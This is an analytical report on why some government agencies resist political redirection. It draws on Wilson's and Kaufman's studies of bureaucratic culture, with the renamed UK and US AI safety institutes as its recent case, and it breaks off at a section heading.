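# Organizational culture and agency age as resistance to political redirection

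## What political redirection is, and the two AI institutes that raise the question

Political redirection is a deliberate change, short of abolition, in what a government agency works on or whom it serves, made by the people with authority over it. New governments often attempt it. A party may win an election after promising that the planning office will stop obstructing builders, or that the tax office will pursue large companies instead of small ones, but its ministers then inherit thousands of staff who have their own idea of the job. Some agencies change within months. In others, staff accept the new minister and strategy but go on doing much what they did before. One well-known explanation for the difference is that agencies are hard to redirect when they have a strong culture, meaning that their staff have long agreed on what their work is for.

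The British and American AI Safety Institutes offer a recent case for testing that explanation. Their governments founded these small bodies in the same week of November 2023 to check the most advanced AI systems for danger. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. In each country a different party had taken power before the first renaming, and the new government announced new priorities along with the new name. Perhaps bodies so young and with so few staff never had time to form a culture that could resist. But at least two other explanations fit the same facts, and the institutes may have changed less than their new names suggest.

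### Principals, and what they can do to an agency

Political scientists call an agency's political superiors, such as a president, minister or legislature, its principals. Most agencies have several. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The institute's director therefore answers to the head of NIST, the commerce secretary, the president, and Congress, which approves the institute's funding.

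Principals do not always agree, and it is not always clear which of them is in charge. In spring 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the institute jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from the news site The Information. That August, members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its test reports, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News.

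An invented case helps to separate the things principals can bring about. Suppose a city employs forty inspectors to check restaurant kitchens, and a new mayor takes office who thinks they are too hard on small cafés. Some time later, one of these will be true:

- Abolition: the mayor has closed the inspectorate. Another office may have picked up its duties, but the group of people who did them together has gone.
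- Redirection of tasks: the inspectors now spend most of the week helping new cafés to open, and they check a kitchen only after a complaint.
- Change of name only: the inspectorate has become the Food Business Partnership, and nobody has asked it for anything else.
- Absorption of a new principal: the mayor did ask for something else, and sent a new chief with written orders to go easy. The inspectors came to the launch and put the new words in their reports. Two years on, they visit as many kitchens as before and close as many.

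The last two look the same from outside, because in both the agency has a new name and does its old work. They differ in whether anyone pressed the agency to change. An inspectorate that no mayor ever pressed has not resisted anything, so a new name over unchanged work is not, by itself, evidence of a strong culture. Ministers announce redirection and absorption in the same language, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at the staff's daily work.

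An agency's work can also change because its subject has changed, without any political direction. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said that the institute would adjust its activities within its overall mission and that its testing priorities would probably expand. When a later technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the institute's new name to a parliamentary committee, he pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. If Kyle (2025) was right, some turn towards security might have come under any government.

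### Culture, sense of mission and professional norms

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson treated an organization's culture as the lasting, shared way its members think about their central tasks and about each other. The kitchen inspectors share an understanding that their job is to find whatever is going to make somebody ill. This isn't written down, but new inspectors learn it from the stories older ones tell and by noticing which colleagues the others admire. When the new chief tells them to "be supportive", they take it as an instruction about manners and keep inspecting kitchens as they did before.

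Wilson says an agency has a sense of mission when its staff and managers both widely share and warmly endorse its culture. An agency can have a culture without a sense of mission, because its workforce may share a way of doing things that it finds tedious or that its managers want to drop. In an inspectorate with a sense of mission, the mayor's order has to pass through supervisors who believe in closing dirty kitchens. They can weaken the order without defying it by scheduling the advice sessions for the quiet weeks.

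Professional norms are standards of good work that staff bring from an occupation outside the agency, such as law, forestry or machine-learning research. If the inspectors trained in environmental health alongside people who now work in other cities, the mayor cannot simply decide what temperature is safe for cooked chicken. An inspector who approved a bad kitchen would lose standing with people the mayor does not employ. Such norms can slow a new boss's changes even in an office that opened last year, which matters for the two institutes because both recruited technical specialists from outside government.

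This report is about when agencies hold their course, not whether staff ought to slow a new boss. People who voted for the mayor because of the cafés have a reasonable complaint against inspectors who carry on as before. In what follows, "protect" means only "help an agency hold its course".

### What the two institutes were for

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team already studying the risks of advanced AI. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and building the country's AI capacity stayed in the department. Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, described the change as a move to a more permanent structure in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee.

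Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT gave it three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The testing was to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as aid with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons;
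- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's own safeguards against misuse;
- loss of control, meaning systems that might deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist attempts to intervene.

The institute was explicitly not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe and would have no say over whether a company released one. Its founders included both safety and security in its scope from the beginning, which matters when judging how much the later change of name meant.

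As part of NIST, the US institute had a broader brief with more emphasis on standards. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it was to lead the federal government's work on AI safety and trust, especially the evaluation of the most advanced models. It was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also listed reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. Six months later, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading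 its practices, and supporting the institutions and coordination around it.

The US institute was always smaller than the British one. By late 2026 it had $10 million a year, which the ABC News story put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

### Names and places in government, 2023 to 2026

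The UK institute:

- 26 October 2023: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced the AI Safety Institute. His government published its remit on 2 November and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).
- 14 February 2025: Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had won power the previous July, renamed it the AI Security Institute, as the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* records. It stayed in DSIT.
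- 21 July 2026: a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: in Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the government announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would become its vice-chair and also advise a separate AI Taskforce.
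- 12 October 2026: the institute joined the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department in issuing Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In November its own website still placed it in DSIT.

The US institute:

- 1 November 2023: the Commerce Department under President Joe Biden announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST.
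- January 2025: President Donald Trump took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The institute remained, as Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out.
- 3 June 2025: in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed in NIST.
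- April 2026: the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.
- Autumn 2026: after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October.
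- November 2026: CAISSI still had its page on the NIST website. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office.

### Three explanations, and where they part

The first explanation is cultural and rests mainly on Wilson and on Herbert Kaufman, who studied US Forest Service rangers in the 1950s. Principals depend on staff who know how to do the agency's work. If those staff share a settled view of the job, that view survives changes of minister and passes to new recruits. On this view, the institutes were exposed because they were new and many of their staff were on short or probationary terms.

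Another group of scholars would emphasize an agency's age and legal basis over its staff's beliefs. An old agency has users who will complain, a regular line in the budget and supporters in the legislature. An agency that rests on a statute, or whose head serves a fixed term, is harder to redirect than one that a minister can reshape alone. Both institutes were created, and later renamed, by executive announcement. On this account, even a united staff would have made little difference.

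The third view is that elected leaders generally get their way. They appoint the people at the top, set budgets and move offices, and agencies respond, including old ones with strong cultures. Culture might affect how long this takes or how smoothly it happens.

All three predict that the two institutes would yield to redirection. The institutes were young, had weak legal footing and little time to form a culture, and faced principals who wanted something different. They therefore cannot settle the argument alone, and much of the useful evidence comes from older bodies, including some that faced the same governments. Four disagreements matter most.

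One question is whether age protects an agency at all. Researchers can count how many agencies cease to exist at each age, but an agency may last a century and have its work changed completely several times. Survival figures are therefore direct evidence about abolition but only weak evidence about redirection.

A harder question is whether culture changes how an agency responds to pressure. The argument can become circular if an observer sees an agency hold its course, concludes that it must have a strong culture, and then uses that culture to explain why it held its course. Avoiding this requires evidence of the culture from before the pressure began, and evidence that the pressure was real.

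Whether a culture can survive staff turnover may depend on where it comes from. If long-serving staff teach it to newcomers, rapid turnover should erode it. But if much of it comes from a profession, an institute could keep its culture even if it replaced half its researchers every two years, because the replacements would already hold the same standards.

The last is what really changed at the institutes, and even close observers disagreed about it. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the US renaming as continuing the same core mission. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the British renaming as part of a turn towards defence and national security. The press release that took bias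 and freedom of speech out of the British institute's focus also quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

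## Wilson's account: a sense of mission, formed early and hard to change

James Q. Wilson thought that whether a minister's new strategy changes an agency depends on what its front-line staff already take their job to be. Wilson, a political scientist, had spent years studying police departments and federal investigators before he published *Bureaucracy*, which covers armies, prisons, schools, the CIA and the Postal Service. The book contains few statistics and, by his own description, not much theory. Most of it is about how agencies come to do what they do, and what happens when they are given a task they don't want. Less of it is about changes of government, so some of what people now draw from Wilson on that subject is their own addition.

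### How staff come to define the job

Wilson begins with official goals, which are usually too vague to guide anyone's work. *The Public Administration Theory Primer*, by Frederickson, Smith and colleagues, gives his example of the State Department, whose goal is to promote the long-range security and well-being of the nation. A junior diplomat can't work out from that goal whom to meet or what to write down. Wilson calls such front-line staff operators, the people whose work justifies the agency's existence, such as teachers, soldiers and restaurant inspectors. Above them are managers, who coordinate the operators, and executives, who keep the organization going and defend it to outsiders. Congress gives the executives goals but doesn't tell the operators what to do, so the operators' tasks have to come from somewhere else.

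An agency's priorities come partly from the circumstances its staff face. A patrol officer has to deal with whatever is happening when the car pulls up, so handling the situation becomes the job, whatever the statute says about enforcing the law. For inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, breaches of safety rules were clear-cut and easy to write up, while health hazards often mattered more but were hard to measure. The inspectors concentrated on safety, as the policy consultant davekasten recounts in an online review of Wilson's book, and so ended up with priorities that Congress had not chosen.

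Staff also bring ideas about the job from their earlier work, politics and professions. In Wilson's example of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, lawyers preferred cases they could bring to trial quickly, while economists preferred large, slow cases about the structure of an industry. Interest groups and coworkers add pressure. When none of this gives a clear answer, operators can follow procedure to stay out of trouble. Wilson therefore remarked that government agencies "are not billiard balls driven hither and yon" by outside forces, a line his former student John DiIulio quotes in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012).

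Over time, the answers become a culture. The US Office of Justice Programs, in its abstract of the book, emphasizes that each agency forms its culture around its critical tasks, the ones its staff most need to get right. If Wilson is right that values come from tasks, a new chief who begins with a statement of values is starting in the wrong place.

In *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design and Performance*, the economists Besley and Persson offer one explanation for why such a pattern might last. They model culture as something members pass on by socializing one another, and a way of thinking spreads when it does better inside the organization than its rivals. In the model, two organizations with the same technology and the same market can settle into different cultures and stay there. An organization's later culture can therefore depend on where it began, as Wilson's emphasis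 on the early years requires. The model shows how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

An agency whose culture has become a sense of mission is much easier to run. Staff already know when they are doing the job properly and where they can and can't take short cuts, as Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* (2014) explains in its account of the book.

How much this matters depends on what outsiders can see. The same essay describes some of Wilson's types of agency. In a production agency, such as the one that sends out retirement checks, a manager or minister can count the output. In a craft agency, such as an army at war, outsiders can judge the result but not the daily work. In a coping agency, such as the State Department, they can judge neither. Wilson had a further type, the procedural agency, where outsiders can watch the work but can't tell what it achieves.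 A government team that tests AI systems looks most like that, because a minister can count its reports but cannot easily know whether they make anyone safer. A principal who orders a production agency to change can check the figures afterwards, but one who orders diplomats to change has to rely largely on what the diplomats report, which leaves more room for their culture to shape what they do.

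### Founders and formative years

Wilson gives a great deal of weight to an agency's founder, who is the first to define its job. The founder picks the first staff and decides what counts as good work before anyone has habits to defend. A founder who stays long enough also promotes the people who agree, and they train the next recruits. Sociologists call this imprinting, meaning that the conditions in which an organization is founded continue to shape it after they have changed.

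J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, is the obvious case. He took over a bureau with a reputation for scandal, dismissed agents he thought unfit, recruited lawyers and accountants, and imposed strict rules on conduct. The Bureau had existed since 1908, so the formative period on this account can come well after an agency is legally created. It is the time when someone with power over hiring settles what the work is. At the Forest Service, it came at the start, under the first chief, Gifford Pinchot.

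One of Social Security's creators led it for an unusually long time. Arthur Altmeyer worked on the committee that drafted the original proposal in 1934, sat on the three-member board that set up the program, and led it from 1937 to 1953, according to *Arthur J. Altmeyer* by the agency's historian, DeWitt (1997). He was responsible for much of its policy in its founding decades. As davekasten retells it, Wilson described the early agency's employees as people who liked getting checks to the elderly and were good at it. When the agency extended its office hours into nights and weekends, the employees cheered.

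None of these cases suggests that a culture needs decades to form, though it takes decades to see that one has lasted. If a culture takes shape in the founding years, a three-year-old institute with a determined founder and a like-minded first intake could have a stronger one than a ninety-year-old department. This is a problem for the simplest explanation of what happened to the AI institutes, that they were too young to have a culture. That explanation needs to be more specific. Perhaps the founders left before the first recruits had trained anybody, or the staff were too few, or the new government arrived before the work had settled. The dates are consistent with the last possibility, since Labour took office about eight months after the British institute began, and Trump about fourteen months after the Commerce Department announced the American one.

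### What a strong culture does to unwelcome work

One of the three consequences Wilson draws is that staff put less energy and money into tasks that lie outside the culture. Frederickson and colleagues give an example from Harold Seidman, a scholar of federal organization. Officials at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration regard science as their main business, so the nautical and aeronautical charts suffer first when money is short. This can happen even if nobody there is hostile to charts. A government that adds a task to an agency without taking anything away can expect the new task to be treated similarly, and may not find out for years.

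When an agency has two cultures, their members compete to run it. Wilson's cases include the US Navy, whose surface officers, aviators and submariners each have their own idea of what a navy is for. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, extends the idea to ranks within an agency in The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012). The night before the space shuttle Challenger flew in 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the rocket motors fail. A NASA launch manager who was worried about delays rejected the warning, and the agency's top executives never heard it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members. Kettl reads this as a breakdown between the cultures of operators, managers and executives. It is a looser case than the Navy, because the engineers worked for a different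 employer and the dispute was about a schedule. Rival cultures can also make political redirection easier, though Wilson's readers seldom point this out. A new minister can promote people who already want the change, and the government's job is much easier if a third of the staff have wanted it for years.

The consequence closest to political redirection is that staff resist new tasks that don't fit. Wilson's evidence here runs against the common belief that officials always want a bigger empire. According to davekasten's summary:

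- Social Security employees hated judging who was truly disabled, which was slow and adversarial work. The agency missed its deadlines, morale collapsed, and its conflict with Congress dragged on.
- The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could solve a kidnapping.
- The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget.
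- The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon.

In each of these episodes, officials disliked a task, but elected politicians assigned it to their agency or left it there. Social Security took on disability benefits and still runs them. The Reagan administration gave the FBI a share of drug enforcement in 1982. Food stamps are still with the Agriculture Department. The Social Security staff did affect how quickly and how well the work got done, which matters a great deal to someone waiting on a disability claim, but they did not keep the agency on its old course.

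### The price of a sense of mission

Wilson admired agencies with a sense of mission, but he also thought that people who are sure what their job is tend to miss problems outside it. The French army of 1940, one of the book's opening cases, had prepared for a methodical battle under central direction, and German units with more freedom to improvise appeared where French commanders least expected them. The FBI, which Wilson praised, was a later example. Its agents excelled at solving crimes that had already happened, but before September 2001 the Bureau was slow to make preventing terrorism an equal priority. davekasten points out that several of Wilson's favorite organizations, including the Army Corps of Engineers, had very different reputations within a decade or so of the book's publication.

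The same reviewer notes that governments usually give a new threat to an existing agency because it is faster. Going beyond Wilson, he tentatively suggests that if the staff will fight the assignment, it may be better to found an agency whose people want it. One of his examples is preparing for threats from superintelligent computer programs. This is a reasonable argument for creating bodies like the AI institutes, but a new body may still lack an established culture when the next minister takes over, which would make it easier to redirect again.

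Wilson's account also raises a democratic problem. His successful agencies have a clear mission and enough autonomy to pursue it. Legislatures seldom supply the clear mission, so, as Frederickson and colleagues object, more autonomy is likely to mean that officials make more of the policy.

### From new tasks to new governments

Wilson comes close to saying that a strong culture protects an agency from political redirection. He holds that cultures change slowly, and that executives who try to alter an agency's sense of mission take a risk and often meet resistance. He went further in *The Investigators*, his 1978 study of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, writing that leaders and reformers cannot simply choose, define or discard what an agency does in order to meet organizational goals or public demands. DiIulio's essay in The Regulatory Review also quotes this passage. Wilson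 ends his chapter on presidents in *Bureaucracy* by declaring it impossible to make the bureaucracy accountable to them "in any comprehensive or enduring way".

That last remark is weaker support for the cultural explanation than it looks. Law & Liberty's summary gives two reasons for it: staff resist too much interference from the White House, and Congress stands in the president's way. Only the first concerns culture. When Congress agrees with the president or isn't paying attention, much of the obstacle disappears. Wilson also thought that Congress usually didn't know what it wanted from agencies, but could get its way when it did.

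Later readers add that the stronger the culture, the less a new government can change. Wilson's cases can't establish this, because many of them are agencies with strong cultures, and a proper test would need agencies with weak ones facing the same order. He offered no scale for the strength of a culture, and he had "grave doubts that anything worth calling 'organization theory' will ever exist". Frederickson and colleagues treat the book as a source of hypotheses that others can check by watching how officials behave, which seems the right way to use it.

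Social Security is one of the better cases for that purpose because the evidence of its culture, that employees welcomed longer hours, dates from before the pressure, and the pressure was real. The case supports the claim that staff with a strong culture will do new work late and badly if it offends their idea of the job.

Political redirection often consists of stopping old work, and on Wilson's premises a strong culture should do more to hinder a government's new tasks than to prevent its cuts. An official who dislikes a new task can do it slowly at little personal risk, but one who wants to continue a canceled task needs money, colleagues and permission, all of which a minister can withdraw. Testers at an AI institute also need access to the systems they test, usually from the companies that built them. A shared belief that the work matters may keep some of it going under another heading,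 at least for a while, but can't fund it.

He also expected national differences. According to Law & Liberty's summary of his chapter on other countries, British officials rely more on professional self-direction and so are often harder for politicians to challenge. That would predict more continuity at the London institute than at the Washington one. But Wilson was describing a career civil service, which only partly fits an institute that recruits technical specialists from outside government.

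### Selznick: when members value the organization for itself

The sociologist Philip Selznick made mission a central idea three decades before Wilson, in *Leadership in Administration* (1957). He described a body seen as an organization as "an expendable tool, a rational instrument engineered to do a job" (quoted in Besharov and Khurana's *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, 2012). It becomes an institution as its members come to value it beyond what the job requires. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *Leadership in administration*, Selznick tested for expendability by asking whether members would feel a loss in giving up their arrangement for a more efficient one. If they would, they belong to an institution in his sense. Most real bodies are some of each, and Selznick thought a leader's main work was to look after the values while still getting the job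 done.

This resembles Wilson's sense of mission, but Wilson's foresters and agents are attached to a kind of work, while Selznick's members may be attached to the organization itself. Under pressure, the two attachments can conflict. Selznick's earlier study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South, describes an example. The Authority's leaders decided to run its farm program through local agencies. As Besharov and Khurana retell it, that choice won over powerful local and national interests and let the Authority survive long enough to build up its electric power business. It also committed the Authority to one fairly prosperous group of farmers, and to opposing conservation policies it had set out to promote.

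The choice came early and shaped the Authority's character for a long time, much as Wilson would expect, but it entrenched a concession to outsiders. Members who value an agency for itself have good reason to fight its abolition. For the same reason, they may accept a change in its work that people devoted only to the work would refuse.

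## Kaufman's account: how the Forest Service made its rangers of one mind

James Q. Wilson cited the US Forest Service as an agency whose founder gave it a lasting sense of mission. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman had already written a book about its inner workings. He set out in the 1950s to explain why the Service's district rangers, scattered across the country, did what headquarters wanted. Rangers, who were then men, each ran one section of a national forest. They fought fires, managed logging and grazing, and looked after visitors, mostly out of sight of their superiors. As *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's introduction to the book, points out, the Service kept control of its rangers even though it could easily have lost it.

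Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960, reissued in 2006) gives an unusually detailed account of how an agency gets its staff to think alike. It does not easily support the idea that culture protects an agency from new governments, though, because Kaufman was explaining why rangers obeyed.

### Five districts, and what pulled them apart

Kaufman came to forestry by accident, according to his memoir *Music of the Squares* (1989). He had arrived in Washington in 1946 convinced that a small group of businessmen ran the country, and he wanted to know how. The evidence was muddled, so he settled for the smaller question of how people reach decisions inside one organization. A research institute in New York had just begun a study of American forestry and gave him a place on it. Rangers suited him because they did similar jobs in different places, so they were easy to compare, and because they had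 enough discretion to affect what happened in the forests.

Kaufman's dissertation covered a single district, which was all the institute could afford, and Columbia University accepted it without much enthusiasm. In 1955 the research organization Resources for the Future offered to pay for more travel, and he extended the work to five districts in different parts of the country. The study can show how the Service's methods influenced a ranger, but five districts are too few to estimate how many rangers strayed from its policies.

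Before explaining the unity, Kaufman set out the reasons to expect disunity:

- Messages between headquarters and the field could go astray or be hard to interpret.
- Each ranger worked face to face with a small group, and such groups develop norms of their own.
- He lived among the ranchers and loggers whose use of the forest he controlled, and might come to take their side. Kaufman called this "capture".
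- He had preferences of his own about what a forest is for.
- The Service preached decentralization, so a ranger who went his own way could say that he was following its philosophy.

### Decisions made in advance

The Service's most direct answer was to leave the ranger less to decide. In the chapter *Procedural Devices for Preforming Decisions*, Kaufman describes how leaders used past experience to anticipate the situations a ranger would meet, sorted them into categories, and prescribed what to do in each. The ranger only had to work out which category applied. If a rancher asked to put more cattle on a meadow, for example, the ranger would decide by checking how the rules classed the land and how many animals that class could carry, rather than by weighing what would be best for the meadow, the rancher and the county.

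These rules set out what a ranger might do, must do and must not do, and he needed clearance from above for larger matters. Budgets and workload plans settled much of the rest, because they committed his money and working days to particular tasks and left little for projects of his own. Leaders also tried to settle differences of opinion before they issued a policy, as O'Leary (2009) notes in her summary of Kaufman in *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves*. Rangers nonetheless felt that they used a lot of discretion, according to Apple (2000) in *Evolution of the Forest Service Toward a Learning Organization*.

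Such devices don't depend on long careers, since a ranger in his first month can look up the rule. But the agency must have been around for a while, because nobody can sort situations into categories before seeing a fair number of them. A new agency has to leave more to judgment, so the judgment of the people it has just hired matters more.

### Finding out who had strayed

Much of the Service's routine paperwork also let superiors check whether rangers were following the rules. Rangers filed reports on what they had done and kept official diaries of how they spent their time, so a superior could compare the two. Specialists from higher offices saw what was going on in the districts while providing services to them. Members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision, which brought it to his superiors' attention.

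Inspectors also visited in person. An early U.S. Forest Service outline for supervising the districts called for supervisors and their deputies to spend at least 30 to 40 percent of their time in the field, up from 20 to 30 percent or less. Employees could keep diaries throughout their careers. The Service has published one employee's diaries, which run from 1926 to 1962 and fill 383 pages, as *Arnold R. "Barney" Standing Diaries, 1926* (2011).

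An agency could introduce most of this within a year, but transfers take longer to work because people must stay in the organization through several moves. The Service moved rangers frequently between districts, partly to give them wide experience and partly to keep them from becoming too loyal to local ranchers. Apple notes from Kaufman's account that transfers also had a side effect, making the Service the one constant in the lives of rangers who kept changing towns.

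### Coming to want what the Service wants

Kaufman thought rules and checks alone could never secure compliance. An employee who wants to carry out an order but lacks the skill will botch it, and a skilled employee who detests the order may do as much damage. So the Service worked on both its rangers' will to conform and their capacity to do so.

The Forest Service selected mostly trained foresters, who already shared much of its outlook. It then trained them further and promoted from within, so anyone with power over a ranger had been through the same process. Social life also strengthened this shared outlook. A former resident of a ranger station, quoted in Forest History Society's *The Greatest Good* (2018), remembered compounds where three families might have fifteen children, and visiting officers who always stayed to dinner. After the first move or two, families knew someone wherever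 they went.

Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity. Rangers did what the organization wanted because they had come to want it themselves. In a passage O'Leary quotes, he wrote that the Service set out to "manipulate the intellects and wills" of its members. He also allowed for exceptions, because rangers filtered every influence through their own values.

Building identification with the agency is the slowest of these devices. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, cite research from 1970 which found that identification grew more from years of service than from promotion. In a 1981 survey, district rangers had been with the Service for 18.6 years on average, and the forest supervisors above them for 25.1. A body founded in 2023 can't have staff with comparable service, whatever contracts it offers. Selecting staff by profession is faster, because universities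 have already trained them, but it can't supply attachment to the agency itself.

### Whose orders?

Kaufman's devices explain why rangers obeyed the Service's own leaders, but most of them don't depend on who those leaders are. Whoever runs the Service can rewrite the manual and look for different faults in the inspection reports. A chief who arrived with a new president's agenda would inherit rangers who, in another phrase O'Leary quotes, valued the organization more than "getting their own way". It would be far easier to carry out that agenda with them than with rangers who had always done as they pleased.

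While Kaufman was writing about rangers, he was also working on a study of New York City's government with his colleague Wallace Sayre. So many officials, unions and interest groups there could veto a proposal that change of any kind looked nearly impossible. In principle, a president needed to win over only one person to change the Forest Service, while a new mayor who wanted change had to win over or defeat every one of these opponents.

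Two things could hinder political redirection of the Service. The first is the habit of choosing the chief from inside the profession. When President Taft dismissed the founding chief, Gifford Pinchot, in 1910, he replaced him with Henry Graves, a forester who had worked closely with Pinchot. Presidents could drop this habit, however. The second is the rangers' beliefs. They may have conformed voluntarily because they shared the Service's aims, or only because they wanted to go along with the Service whatever its aims were. The difference would show only when leaders ordered something that offended the staff's idea of good forestry.

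The growth of logging after the Second World War partly tests whether a cohesive agency can change direction. MacCleery's *Re-inventing the United States Forest Service* divides the agency's history into custodial management, production forestry and ecosystem management. Timber harvests on the national forests were modest before the war and rose markedly after it, according to a 2000 article in the policy magazine Regulation. Rangers moved from guarding trees to selling them on a large scale, and morale stayed high. So a cohesive agency can change its daily work a great deal when its leaders want it to. But foresters could welcome this change, since their training had long treated a forest as a crop.

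O'Leary's story of Claude Ferguson involves an order that staff opposed. Ferguson joined the Service in 1940 and held posts in Missouri, Wisconsin, Illinois and Michigan before taking charge of the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana in 1966, a career much like the one Kaufman described. In 1971 he stepped down at his own request and stayed on the staff. His successor, Donald Girton, decided to open trails to motorcycles and other off-road vehicles. Ferguson recalled that nobody supported the decision at any staff meeting he attended. Girton called this an "erroneous consensus". Written comments from the public ran 20 to 1 against the decision, but Girton went ahead.

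Ferguson secretly helped a conservation group, the Izaak Walton League, write an appeal asking the Service's regional office to set the policy aside. In August 1974, before answering the appeal, the Service began a crash project to build the trails. Ferguson then gave the League a sworn statement for a lawsuit, and a federal court halted the trails that October. This case covers only one forest, and the account of the meetings is Ferguson's own. If it is accurate, the staff's shared professional view did not prevent one determined superior from doing what he liked. Stopping him took a court and an employee willing to break the Service's rules about public controversy.

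### The hazards of managerial success

Kaufman was uneasy that the agency's excellence came largely from instilling a way of thinking in its members. In his memoir he wrote that this reminded him of *Brave New World* and *1984*, although he never claimed the Service went nearly that far. He also warned that the better the Service became at shaping its people to fit the existing organization, the more trouble it would have adapting when conditions changed. In the book he called this "the hazards of managerial success".

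Kaufman expected the agency to be furious. He sent its officers the descriptive chapters first, so that they couldn't later attack his conclusions by disputing the facts. They raised no objections, and he learned much later that they had been delighted because they thought the portrait was wholly favorable. Most other readers also missed the warning. Apple's paper credits Kaufman with concluding that the Service remained flexible and open to new ideas.

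In the early 1990s the Service invited Kaufman back to bring the book up to date. He told his hosts that their cohesion had contained "the seeds of its own ultimate undoing". *Kaufman's Paradox* (Iverson, 2017) quotes the talk at length. Iverson was a Forest Service economist for 29 years and helped to found a group of dissenting employees, so he is hardly neutral, and his claim that the agency buried the talk rests mainly on how few traces of it he could find online. He thinks that what foresters called professionalism did partly shield them from politicians and companies, as they believed, but that it also made them rigid and blinded them to the possibility that those interests had captured them anyway.

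### Did the politics matter more?

For over half a century hardly anyone tested whether Kaufman's devices had produced the results he admired. In *Questioning Kaufman*, Fleischman (2017) argues that they were only part of the cause. He says Kaufman left out political context, meaning the agency's dealings with courts, legislators, the president, interest groups and local people, and in particular the coalition of political actors who shared the Service's goals. Fleischman examines two cases with structures similar to the one Kaufman described but worse results, India's forest departments and the Forest Service itself in recent times. He attributes both the worse results and the differences in structure to politics. He argues that coalitions around an agency use the everyday implementation of policy to get outcomes that they could not get by changing laws or organization charts alone.

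He also criticizes Kaufman for describing the Service's relations with the outside world, in the book's introduction, as "extraneous for the most part" to its subject.

In *Let's Look Again*, a one-page reply in the same journal, Kaufman (2017) answered that he had wanted to know only how policy became action in the field, and had never tried to judge the policy. He pointed out that the first part of the book does cover political pressures, including how Pinchot maneuvered to place the Service in the Department of Agriculture because the timber industry had more influence in the Department of the Interior. His warning about managerial success was also partly about politics, and he thought later events had justified it.

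Both men have a point, and they are to some extent answering different questions. Kaufman explains why a ranger in Montana and a ranger in Georgia followed the same policy. Fleischman asks why the policy worked and why the agency was free to run itself that way. Fleischman's question matters more for political redirection. By Apple's account, the Service met relatively little criticism from Congress or the public in the 1950s and 1960s. Kaufman therefore studied the agency when no principal was pushing hard against it, and his fieldwork does not test what would happen if one did.

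Comparing the countries is difficult because India's forest departments differ from the American agency in many ways besides their politics. Fleischman's earlier survey of research on those departments, *Understanding India's forest bureaucracy* (2016), also gives more weight to what happens inside an agency. Good work in the departments seemed related to foresters' wish to show professional competence, and some failures came from unsuitable internal arrangements that foresters devised themselves.

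### Logging, and the loss of control

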